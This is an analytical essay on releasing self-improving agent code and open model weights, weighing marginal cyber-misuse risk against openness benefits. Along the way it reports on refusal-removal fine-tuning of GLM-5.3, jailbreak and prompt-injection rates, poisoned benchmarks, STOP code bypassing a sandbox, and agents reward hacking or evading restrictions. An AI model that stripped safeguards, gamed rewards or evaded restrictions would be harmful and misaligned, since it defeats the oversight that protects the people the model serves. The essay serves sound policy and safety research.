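Publishing an evolved agent saves a malicious user the cost of the search that produced it, which was an estimated $22,000 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run. That saving is shrinking, though. Liu and colleagues evolved their Polyglot agent in about 40 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, which would cost less than $1,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per processor.

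An experiment's logs become more valuable when its model is no longer available, because they are then the only way to see how the original agents behaved. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since deprecated. Logs need cleaning before release, and Zhang and colleagues promised to remove access keys and any other sensitive text.

Published task sets can cause trouble if they end up in an AI company's training data. For this reason, *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* published only the programs that generate its poisoned benchmark tasks. Each program carries a banner and creates a warning file when run. These labels are outside the files that agents read, so other researchers can repeat the experiments without changing them.

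### What researchers released, and their reasons

| Release | What they published | What they said about it |
|---|---|---|
| Zelikman and colleagues, STOP | The loop, the first improver and an evolved one, printed in the paper | Only the scaffold improves, so this is "not full recursive self-improvement" |
| Hu and colleagues, ADAS | Code, with safety warnings | Publication is "net beneficial" |
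| Zhang and colleagues, Darwin Gödel Machine | Code, logs and full lineage; the plan leaves out parts that grant elevated system access | The research benefits "outweigh the risks" |
| *Hyperagents* | Code, logs and an evolved grader for mathematics | The logs are there "for auditing" |
| Liu and colleagues, Mendel Gödel Machine | Code | The release is for sandboxed research; they discourage "unconstrained deployment" |

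STOP is an early case, and its paper discusses concerns about self-improving technology and measures how often the generated code bypassed a sandbox. The paper's main reassurance is that the language model itself doesn't change, which is true and limits how far such a system can go. But a better scaffold can still make a large difference. An improver evolved on one problem raised the score on another, a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT, from 21.2% to 75.1% without further optimization.

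Hu and colleagues give the fullest argument for publishing. They say that publishing shows how easily anyone with access to a model can build such a system, without expensive hardware. If they are right, withholding the code would have protected very little. But they could have given that warning in the paper without releasing a working copy of the system.

Hu and colleagues also argue that agents written as explicit code are easier to audit. But reading the code isn't always enough. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, the workflow that weakened refusals looked harmless until someone ran it. This is a good reason to publish runnable code with its settings, not just extracts. Hu and colleagues add that continued development of self-improving AI "appears inevitable". Even if it is, a particular release could speed it up.

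Zhang and colleagues compare benefits and risks without estimating either, but their precautions are more concrete. They plan to release the code with sandboxing on by default, document its intended use, and leave out anything that grants elevated access. The plan doesn't list the excluded parts, and users can always give the agent their own permissions. The code also carries a warning that anyone who uses it accepts the risks, but this doesn't protect other people the agent might harm.

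Of the reasons *Hyperagents* gives for openness, auditing is the easiest to test, because outsiders can check whether the logs are complete. The paper also warns that today's safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as these systems improve, so its case for openness applies to the present system and would have to be made again for a stronger one.

Liu and colleagues address misuse most directly, writing that scaffold improvements could help people produce malicious software or exploit vulnerable systems "if isolation is removed". Anyone who downloads the code can remove the isolation, so advising against removing it will influence only people who already want to behave responsibly.

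### The argument that published code enables misuse

The argument has four premises:

1. The code works outside the laboratory that wrote it.
2. It adds a capability that a malicious user lacks.
3. That capability serves harmful tasks.
4. The user can remove the safeguards.

If any of them is false, the argument fails.

Outsiders can run the code. Roesner and Kohno took three systems from their public repositories, connected them to different models and got all three to modify themselves. The improvements also carry over to new benchmarks to some extent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for the starting agent, and its Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0%. But a gain on one benchmark can disappear on a harder one, as the HGM agent's drop on SWE-bench Pro showed. Zhang and colleagues did not deploy their evolved agents in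 real development, so it is less certain how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary software work.

The premise about added capability depends on what people can already download. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools, and a first step towards estimating it is

added capability = score with the released scaffold − score with the best scaffold already public

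Papers usually report the gain over their own starting agent, which researchers often keep simple so that improvement is easy to see. The gain over methods that are already public can be much smaller. With the scaffold that Liu and colleagues evolved, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 75.0% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 45.0% with the starting agent and 70.0% with a scaffold evolved using HGM, an earlier method with public code. For someone who has that model and can already use HGM, the new scaffold adds five points, or three tasks out of 60, which could easily be chance.

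The Darwin Gödel Machine's results on SWE-bench are similar. Its best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, and fell short of the best closed ones. The premise has better support on Polyglot, where the evolved agent far outscored Aider, an open-source coding assistant that people had tested against the benchmark for about a year. Liu and colleagues report that their scaffold lifted a small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, above GPT-5 on Polyglot. If so, someone without an account at an AI company could get results on these exercises that previously required one. But the same agent did far worse on SWE-bench Pro, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen public benchmark material in training.

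Better coding agents could plausibly help with harmful work, because editing files precisely and retrying failed attempts are useful whatever the program is for. Both Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues accept that their systems are dual-use. The loop in *Hyperagents* raises another concern because it also improved agents at judging papers and designing rewards for robots. In principle, a malicious user could aim such a loop at any goal that a program can score.

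However, all the gains described above come from harmless tasks. Fixing a known bug in a public project, with tests to confirm the repair, is quite different from attacking a system whose owners are defending it. Someone who can build a reliable scorer for a harmful goal probably already has much of the skill needed to achieve it. Nobody has measured how evolved agents do on harmful tasks, so the size of this effect is a guess. A group with an unusually strong agent should have a qualified outsider test it privately on such tasks before release.

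Users can nearly always remove the safeguards in the code, because a sandbox setting, a time limit or a warning is text that they can delete. Some safeguards also disappear unintentionally. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the budget limits into the improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver dropped them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

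A default sandbox is still worth including because it protects honest users from accidents, and careless users are probably more common than malicious ones. The safeguards that matter against a malicious user are the foundation model's refusals and the provider's monitoring. Users can't delete the monitoring, but they can avoid it by choosing an open-weight model.

Of the four premises, the one about added capability currently has the weakest support. It also depends heavily on which models people can get.

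### How much the code depends on the model

In 2023, a self-improving scaffold needed one of the best models available. Zelikman and colleagues tested one such scaffold, STOP, on a puzzle of finding a hidden rule in noisy data. The average score rose over successive rounds with GPT-4, but the improver made itself worse with GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model Mixtral.

Roesner and Kohno provide more recent evidence. They had to find models that could operate the three systems they wanted to attack. The table shows whether each model could carry out the self-improvement step. The Darwin Gödel Machine column is for their modified version of that system.

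| Model | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (open weights) | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| gpt-oss-120b (open weights) | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open weights) | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open weights) | Not reported | Not reported | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With Hyperagents, the three open-weight models produced only empty or broken changes. A malicious user who downloads Hyperagents today may therefore need a closed model, whose provider can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close the account. This lowers the present risk of the most general of the three systems. This protection is weaker for the Darwin Gödel Machine, because two open-weight models could operate it.

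The failures may come partly from a poor fit between model and code. The *Hyperagents* team ran its Polyglot experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Roesner and Kohno describe as frontier-class, failed at the task in 2026. Roesner and Kohno suggest that gpt-oss-120b struggled with the Self-Improving Coding Agent because the agent's instructions are so open-ended, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's prompt lists specific mistakes to avoid. If that is the reason, a user could get a weaker model working by rewriting the prompt, which is much easier than training a better model.

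A strong model is also becoming less necessary. Liu and colleagues ran their whole loop on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has far fewer weights than the gpt-oss model that failed on two of the systems in the table. The comparison isn't direct, because the Mendel Gödel Machine is a different system, but the result shows that a current self-improvement loop can work without a large or closed model.

Published scaffolds can also remain useful after the models they were built with are replaced. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent raised the score of o3-mini, a model it hadn't evolved with, from 23.0% to 33.0%. Liu and colleagues moved the scaffold that Qwen had evolved on Polyglot to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it solved 96.9% of the full benchmark. They see this as a cheap way to develop agents, since a small model can do the search and a stronger one can use the result. A malicious user could likewise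 save a published scaffold and run it with a stronger open-weight model when one comes out.

However, old scaffolds don't always suit new models. Hu and colleagues evolved agents with GPT-3.5 on ARC, a set of visual logic puzzles, then tried them with other models.

| Agent | With GPT-3.5 | With Claude Sonnet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best hand-designed agent for that model | 8.0% | 39.3% |
| Evolved agent that did best with GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 38.7% |
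| Evolved agent that did best with Claude Sonnet | 12.7% | 48.3% |

The design that scored highest on the older model did no better than a hand-made agent on the stronger model, while another evolved design kept a nine-point lead. Hu and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 needed an elaborate feedback process because it was poor at checking its own answers, and that the better models didn't need one. A published scaffold may therefore become more useful or obsolete with the next model, and its developer can't know which when releasing it.

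Before publishing, a group can test its system with the best open-weight models and compare the result with the best public agent. If the system does little or no better, the immediate risk of releasing it is low. But the group can't test it with next year's models, and it can't withdraw the code once it is public. A group that waits can still publish later, which is a good reason to wait if the system is well ahead of anything public. Otherwise, waiting mainly delays the discovery of the system's flaws.

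### What outsiders have found in published code

Roesner and Kohno chose the three systems for their poisoning study partly because the code was public. If only the papers had been published, they could not have rewritten the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions or added a security reviewer to the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

They also found an ordinary bug that left the hidden answers in the task repositories' history. They reported it to the Hyperagents researchers, who confirmed both the bug and the fix. The older models in the original experiments may never have exploited it. Anyone can now search the published logs to check, which matters to people who rely on the original scores.

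Publishing the code didn't expose this fault quickly. Roesner and Kohno used a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine's code from August 2025, and their paper came out in 2026. They found the fault by running the code with a newer model and reading what it did. Groups that publish code should therefore make it easy to rerun, and should rerun it themselves when a stronger model appears.

Attackers can also use open code, for example to rehearse an attack with a poisoned benchmark on their own copy. Roesner and Kohno reduced this risk somewhat by sending a draft to the researchers whose systems they had attacked and encouraging them to warn their users. They also published their own code, data and logs so others can test defences against the same attack.

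None of the release statements discussed here cites a documented misuse of a released self-improving system. This is weak evidence that misuse hasn't happened, because researchers usually write these statements before or at the time of release, and none of the statements describes a search for misuse. Roesner and Kohno say that, to their knowledge, nobody yet uses the three systems to write production code, but that concerns ordinary use. Misuse would also be hard to trace, because nobody can tell from a malicious program whether an evolved agent or an ordinary coding assistant helped to write it.

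For systems about as capable as these, the case for publishing the loop, the starting agent and cleaned logs seems stronger than the case against. Other people can already build similar loops, and outside researchers have found faults by running the code. Evolved agents need a separate decision, based on what each one can do. The grader released with *Hyperagents* raised accuracy at marking mathematical proofs from 56.1% to 60.1%, and it seems hard to do much harm with it. But if a coding agent improves a freely available model much more than any public scaffold does, its developers should test it on harmful tasks before deciding whether to release it.

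## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A downloaded self-improving loop still needs a foundation model, and a company that hosts one can refuse to serve a malicious user. Open weights remove this last outside check because anyone can download them and run the model without the company.

Most of the self-improving systems described so far leave their foundation model frozen, so their developers have no new weights to publish. The decision falls mainly to companies that train foundation models and to groups whose self-improvement loop retrains or edits one.

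### What a developer gives up

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, strengthen the safeguards, choose who gets access and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes all these options, because copies can spread to private machines that nobody monitors.

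If someone finds a reliable way around a hosted model's refusals, the developer can fix the problem for every user. Once the weights are public, the developer can still publish a corrected version, but a person who wants harmful answers will keep the old one. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model or editing the weights directly.

AISI also lists benefits of open weights. Users can run a model privately, adapt it to their own work, and keep using it without a provider changing or retiring it. Some safety research also needs the weights. Local use and stability matter a lot in a self-improvement experiment because they let the sandbox run with no outside connection and make the experiment repeatable.

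### A self-improving loop without a provider

The table compares a loop that calls a hosted model with one that runs on local weights. The comparison is an inference from how hosting works, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a self-improving system.

| Task | Loop that calls a hosted model | Loop on local weights |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a harmful goal | The provider can inspect requests | Only the operator sees them |
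| Stopping the run | The provider can close the account | Only the operator, or whoever controls the hardware, can stop it |
| Correcting weak refusals | The provider can update the model | The operator can ignore the update |
| Limiting changes to the weights | The provider decides whether to offer fine-tuning | The operator can let the loop change anything |

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* makes the same point about ordinary use. An organization that runs a model locally has to handle access control, logging and monitoring itself. That is manageable for a careful group, but a malicious operator will do none of it.

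A provider has limited power to intervene. It sees the requests to its model but not what the outer loop does with the answers, and a request to improve a coding agent looks much the same whatever the agent is for. Many companies host open-weight models for a fee and can also close accounts, but a customer can then move to another host or run the model on a rented server.

*Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers some reassurance in a footnote, saying that, as things stand, people who have a model's weights can use the model but can't improve on it. It adds that if AI had depended on simple algorithms that could leak, anyone holding one could have become their own frontier lab.

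If self-improvement methods get much better, a published model could become the starting point for stronger ones that nobody chose to release. Zhang and Li edited a model's weights to make it slightly more accurate, and Liu and colleagues improved an open-weight model's performance by evolving its scaffold. Neither result comes close to training the next generation of models.

### What a published model adds to cyberattacks

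Whether this loss of control matters depends on the marginal risk of the release. For cyberattacks, that means comparing what attackers can do with and without the new weights, and considering how much the weights help defenders. A model can be very good at hacking and still add little risk if an equally good one is already free to download.

The best-documented case is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it specifically to improve at finding vulnerabilities. The company held the weights back for additional safety checks, then published them on August 25, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

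A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's tests of the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its hacking skills. The table combines figures from Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

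| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview | Other models |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Complete attacks on a browser component, in 410 attempts | 50 (12%) | 56 (14%) | Not listed here |
| Full control of a program, on 100 randomly chosen tasks | 4% | 6% | 0% for GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |

The two leading models differ by 1.5 percentage points on the browser test. If the attempts were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the test can't show which model is better. On the other test, GLM-5.3 succeeded only four times, but four other models, three of them with public weights, never succeeded. For someone limited to open models, GLM-5.3 added a skill that the others hadn't shown on these tasks.

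Anthropic also had security researchers work with the model. In one session, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built a working attack from publicly known flaws. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. To measure how much the model added, we would also need to know how long the same people would have taken with an older model. We can infer even less about how much it would help beginners, who might not know which flaws to start with or whether the attack had worked.

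Irregular, an AI security research firm, ran a harder test in October. Each of its 13 scenarios required a chain of dependent steps through a simulated network. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 may match a restricted model from the spring on single attacks, but it seems well behind the best closed models on long ones.

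Some of the model's measured skill at finding flaws may also come from memory. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, although sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Remembering the original code makes a planted change much easier to find, but helps less with a flaw that was already in the original.

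That behaviour is also a warning for anyone who runs a self-improving loop on GLM-5.3. Irregular counts it as reward hacking, and a loop that rewarded those answers would favour agents that break instructions.

### What attackers and defenders already had

The answer to the second question depends on what an attacker would otherwise have used. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the bugs that advanced models find, without using those models. Compared with an expert team, an open model mainly saves time and money. For someone who has no such team and can't access a restricted model, it may make an attack possible.

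The cost savings are large. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though it made less progress in each. But these prices are for hosted models, and a host can keep logs and close accounts.

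Running the model fully privately costs more. Tom's Hardware calculates that someone who rents eight high-end processors to run GLM-5.3 would pay about $8,400 and wait 11 and a half days for 100 million tokens. It concludes that cost may be the biggest hurdle for a malicious user. But the calculation assumes 100 tokens per second, and a server that handles many requests at once usually produces far more in total. The cost will deter casual users more than organized ones, because a criminal group could afford even the full price if it expected to make more from an attack. The smaller Flash version should also be cheaper to run.

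Defenders benefit from the same skills. With the weights, a company can run the model on its own computers to search its code for flaws without sending the code to anyone. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do.

Developers can help defenders without publishing a model's weights. Through Project Glasswing, trusted defenders got access to Claude Mythos Preview and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, while the weights stayed private. The main disadvantage is that Anthropic chooses who takes part, whereas a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program can download an open model without asking permission.

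Finding a flaw also helps an attacker sooner than a defender, because the defender has to write a repair and get it to every user, while the attacker needs only one system that hasn't installed it. Defenders therefore benefit most when they get the ability to find flaws some time before attackers do, which makes the lag between closed and open models important.

### How long the closed models stay ahead

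AISI measured this lag for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, by comparing their release dates with those of closed models that had performed about as well.

One part of the evaluation used 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically trained beginners to expert work. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The other part used simulated networks. The main one required 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model had 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens.

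CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed GLM-5.2 separately with its own tests.

| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
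| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI's headline estimate is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 7-month figure is for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model did worse on the simulated network than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best at the time.

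The last row suggests that cyber skills spread somewhat faster than general ability. CAISI likened GLM-5.2's overall performance to that of a model released six months before it, in December 2025. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, the general lag is also about six months and has been for several years.

A lag in months doesn't measure the gap in capability. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. So CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models, even though its nearest equivalent was only four months old. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its result whether open models would repeat the April jump. By August, GLM-5.3 had largely matched that jump on Anthropic's browser test.

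But the lag between open and closed models depends on which skill a study measures. On a benchmark for detecting vulnerabilities, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for its own open model, GLM-5.3, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. On a benchmark for building attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

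The evaluations may also underestimate what a determined user can get from open weights. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open models and thinks this slightly lowered their scores. A self-improving loop does that kind of tuning, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is one of the models that gained from an evolved scaffold on ordinary programming tasks. Closed models can also gain from better scaffolds, so open models' lag wouldn't necessarily shrink, but users could get more capability without going through a provider.

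### How well refusals survive

In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that the evaluators ran weights locally, without the filters a company might add to its own service. When they used a common technique for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests and the US models answered 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

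The US group included gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. If its results were close to the group's average, a model with published weights can still have strong refusals. DeepSeek's model was also 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. An evolving agent regularly reads unfamiliar code and old logs, so a team choosing a model for its self-improvement loop should test for this weakness too.

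Those tests measured the model as its developer shipped it. Anthropic also tested an altered copy of GLM-5.3 in which the researchers had weakened the refusals. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that this copy took part in harmful work in 100% of simulated tests, while the model with its original weights did so in 64% under one technique and 92% under another.

None of the techniques worked against Claude with its safeguards on. But outsiders can't alter Claude, because they don't have its weights. Much of its advantage therefore comes from its weights being private, and would disappear if someone stole or published them.

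The altered GLM-5.3 refused only about 3%, 2% and 12% of requests on three standard sets of harmful prompts. It did as well as the original on science questions and lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. The alteration took about 2,200 processor-hours and cost roughly $4,400. Tom's Hardware attributes that cost to the smaller Flash model, while ITmedia doesn't distinguish between the two models. Either way, removing the refusals costs far less than training a model, and a malicious user can avoid that cost by downloading a copy someone else has altered.

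Developers are trying to make models whose refusals are hard to remove. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, mentions a recent preprint that found that no current method withstands every attack. For now, anyone estimating marginal risk should assume that a capable attacker has a copy without refusals. Refusals still help with users who ask for something harmful on impulse and give up when the model declines.

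### Demonstrated capability and observed misuse

All of these results come from controlled tests, which show only that a model can do something. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-protected company. Anthropic's tests also ran in isolated environments.

Neither AISI's evaluation nor the Tom's Hardware account of Anthropic's report describes a real attack traced to someone using one of these models. The lack of such evidence counts for less than it would with a hosted model, because nobody has a central record of what people do with downloaded weights. Attackers have no reason to disclose which model they used, and investigators may never find out.

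There is little public evidence of escapes either. The Straits Times cites a Reuters review of at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents built on Chinese models, but none of those agents had escaped its operator's control. The clearest real-world harm of 2026, the breach of Hugging Face, came from closed models run by their own developer, a risk that keeping weights private doesn't remove.

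### Who wants what

Anthropic is the most prominent critic of releasing highly capable weights. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, recalls that Dario Amodei told Congress three years earlier that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", because nobody can monitor a public model or revoke access to it. More recently, the company said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which leaves room for many releases. Astral Codex Ten calls the statement ambiguous, since the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year, and Anthropic's own tests suggest that one already had such skills by August.

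On July 24, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, promoted an open letter urging Washington not to over-restrict open models. Krikorian, whose company Mozilla signed the letter, counts 35 companies as signatories, including Microsoft and Palantir. By August, according to Astral Codex Ten, more than a hundred had signed. Huang argued that open models strengthen security and speed up innovation. According to the letter, as quoted in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, competition also keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands".

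Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for releasing models openly is that it prevents a mass concentration of power and treats the technology as a public good, according to Newsroom America's summary of her view. If a handful of companies control a technology that everyone depends on, they can raise prices, change the rules or cut off users they dislike. The hacking tests don't address this argument because they measure a different harm.

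Open weights reduce the power of the organizations that train models but don't end it. Someone still has to pay for the hardware, and very few organizations can train a competitive model from scratch. Krikorian thinks control is moving from the model to the scaffold around it, which determines what an agent can access and remember. If he is right, publishing scaffolds would do much to spread power, and the case for publishing a self-improving system's code is already fairly strong.

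The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that government restriction is now a greater risk than the models themselves. It warns that limits on open models would reduce competition, make tools more expensive and give the government influence over what people can use. It also cites a January 2026 study in which open models reached more than 90% of the performance of closed ones. But an open model closer to the frontier can also contribute more to an attack. Cato makes a good case against treating every open model as dangerous, but it says less about what to do with one that can build attacks its open competitors can't.

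Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, according to Tom's Hardware, is considering a stock market listing. Open models also compete for its customers. Cybernews reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia sells processors to the people who run open models, and many other signatories would gain from cheaper models to build on.

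OpenAI has sided partly with each camp. It signed the letter, but on August 17 its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Governments aren't neutral either. NIST's release about DeepSeek quotes the US commerce secretary saying that American AI "dominates".

These interests are a reason to look for independent measurements, and some exist. CAISI, Irregular and Anthropic all found that GLM-5.3 had stronger cyber skills than earlier open-weight models. They have produced much less evidence on how much those skills will increase real attacks, which is what the two camps mostly disagree about.

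### Does openness help defence?

Supporters of open weights often cite Hugging Face's response to the July breach. The safety filters of closed models blocked the company's analysis, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Cato also cites the case, but mistakenly names Claude as the attacker.

In this case, open weights helped a defender, and closed models had a weakness that their critics had predicted. Filters can't easily distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one, and a defender may not have time to apply for special access during an emergency.

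The Hugging Face case is a strong argument for having some good open models available, but it doesn't establish that defenders need every new model's weights as soon as the model exists. GLM-5.2 was well behind the strongest closed models, but Hugging Face needed a model that would answer, and a fairly capable one was enough. The open model helped after the breach, so the case also can't show whether open models prevent attacks.

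Providers could meet part of the need by approving incident responders in advance. That would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had arranged it before July, and defenders would still depend on a company's decision.

Supporters also compare open models with Linux, the open-source operating system whose large community finds and repairs flaws. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, quoted by Cybernews, says that people can fix vulnerabilities in open models because they can see them. This works well for flaws that hurt the user, because a company running Linux wants the repair and will install it. But someone misusing a model doesn't want better refusals, and will keep using the old copy however quickly the community releases a repaired one.

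### Would others publish anyway?

Krikorian argues that a company can revoke access only for its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. Most developers of powerful open models are outside the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. In an article carried by traeai, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of strong cyber capabilities.

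Much of this is right. A US ban wouldn't remove GLM-5.3 from anyone's computer, and it would bind American developers more than Chinese ones. But the two million models aren't all equivalent to GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two of the best-known alternatives, never succeeded on the Anthropic test where GLM-5.3 succeeded four times, so Z.ai's decision to publish still made a difference.

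That difference doesn't last forever, and a simple formula shows what the argument depends on:

benefit of waiting = m × (a − d)

Here *m* is the number of months until someone else publishes an equally capable model, *a* is the extra harm attackers would do each month with the weights, and *d* is the harm defenders would prevent each month with them. Nobody has good estimates of *a* or *d*, and both would change over time. People who call withholding the weights futile are claiming that *m* is close to zero. If *d* is larger than *a*, as many supporters of open weights believe, withholding them does more harm than good even when *m* is large.

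AISI's lag is a rough estimate of *m* for a company at the closed frontier. If the company keeps its weights private, defenders may have 4 to 7 months before similar skills become available without safeguards. That time helps only if they use it to find and fix flaws. For a company about to publish the strongest open model, *m* is the time until the next open developer catches up, which might be a few months or a few weeks.

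An Astral Codex Ten post argues against seeking an early ban on open models, because the fight would fail and use up political goodwill. It predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking, and that governments will act after the first serious incident, long before the damage becomes catastrophic. That may be good political advice, but a government that acts after an incident can restrict only future releases. The model involved would already be on thousands of machines, along with any altered copies. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if no model published in the meantime can cause irrecoverable harm.

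A small group may use a self-improvement loop to retrain a model whose weights are already public. If the new version scores a point or two higher on ordinary tasks, publishing it gives an attacker almost nothing beyond the original and lets others check the result. If the new version is much better at a dangerous skill, it would need the same scrutiny as a new foundation model, because the group may have the only model with that level of skill.

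The bigger concern for such a group is usually the honest user. Self-training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. This makes little difference to an attacker, who could remove them for a few thousand dollars anyway, but someone who builds a public service on the new weights may assume that they are as safe as the original.

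## Choosing a form of release and meeting the rules

A group that worries about attackers, or about honest users who trust a model too much, can choose a form of release between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues for considering these options because nobody can recall published weights. The forms of release differ mainly in what the developer can still do when something goes wrong.

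### Between secrecy and full publication

| Form of release | Replication | Misuse | Monitoring | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Others have to rebuild the system, and small differences may change the result | Adds least, although a skilled reader can rebuild the loop | None | Impossible |
| Code without evolved agents | Others can repeat the search at its full cost | A malicious user has to pay for the search and supply a model | None | Impossible once someone has a copy |
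| Access for vetted researchers | A few people can check the result closely | Depends on the vetting | Good on the developer's servers, poor if researchers receive files | The developer can close accounts but can't recall files |
| Hosted service | Others can test behaviour but not inspect the weights | The developer can filter requests | Good | The developer can switch it off |
| Delayed weights | Limited at first, then complete | Attackers wait, and defenders get time to prepare | Good until publication | Possible until publication |
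| Full weights | Complete, if the code and settings come too | Anyone can remove the refusals | None | Impossible |

Vetted researchers should normally get an account on the developer's server rather than a copy of the weights, which they could pass on or have stolen. If their research needs the weights themselves, the developer could let them run experiments on its own hardware.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, recommend widening access in stages and watching for unexpected uses before the last step. They contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI reversed an update to the hosted GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. According to SmarterX, Thinking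 Machines Lab has proposed a similar approach that starts with a monitored service and ends with releasing the full weights, with each step depending on the evidence.

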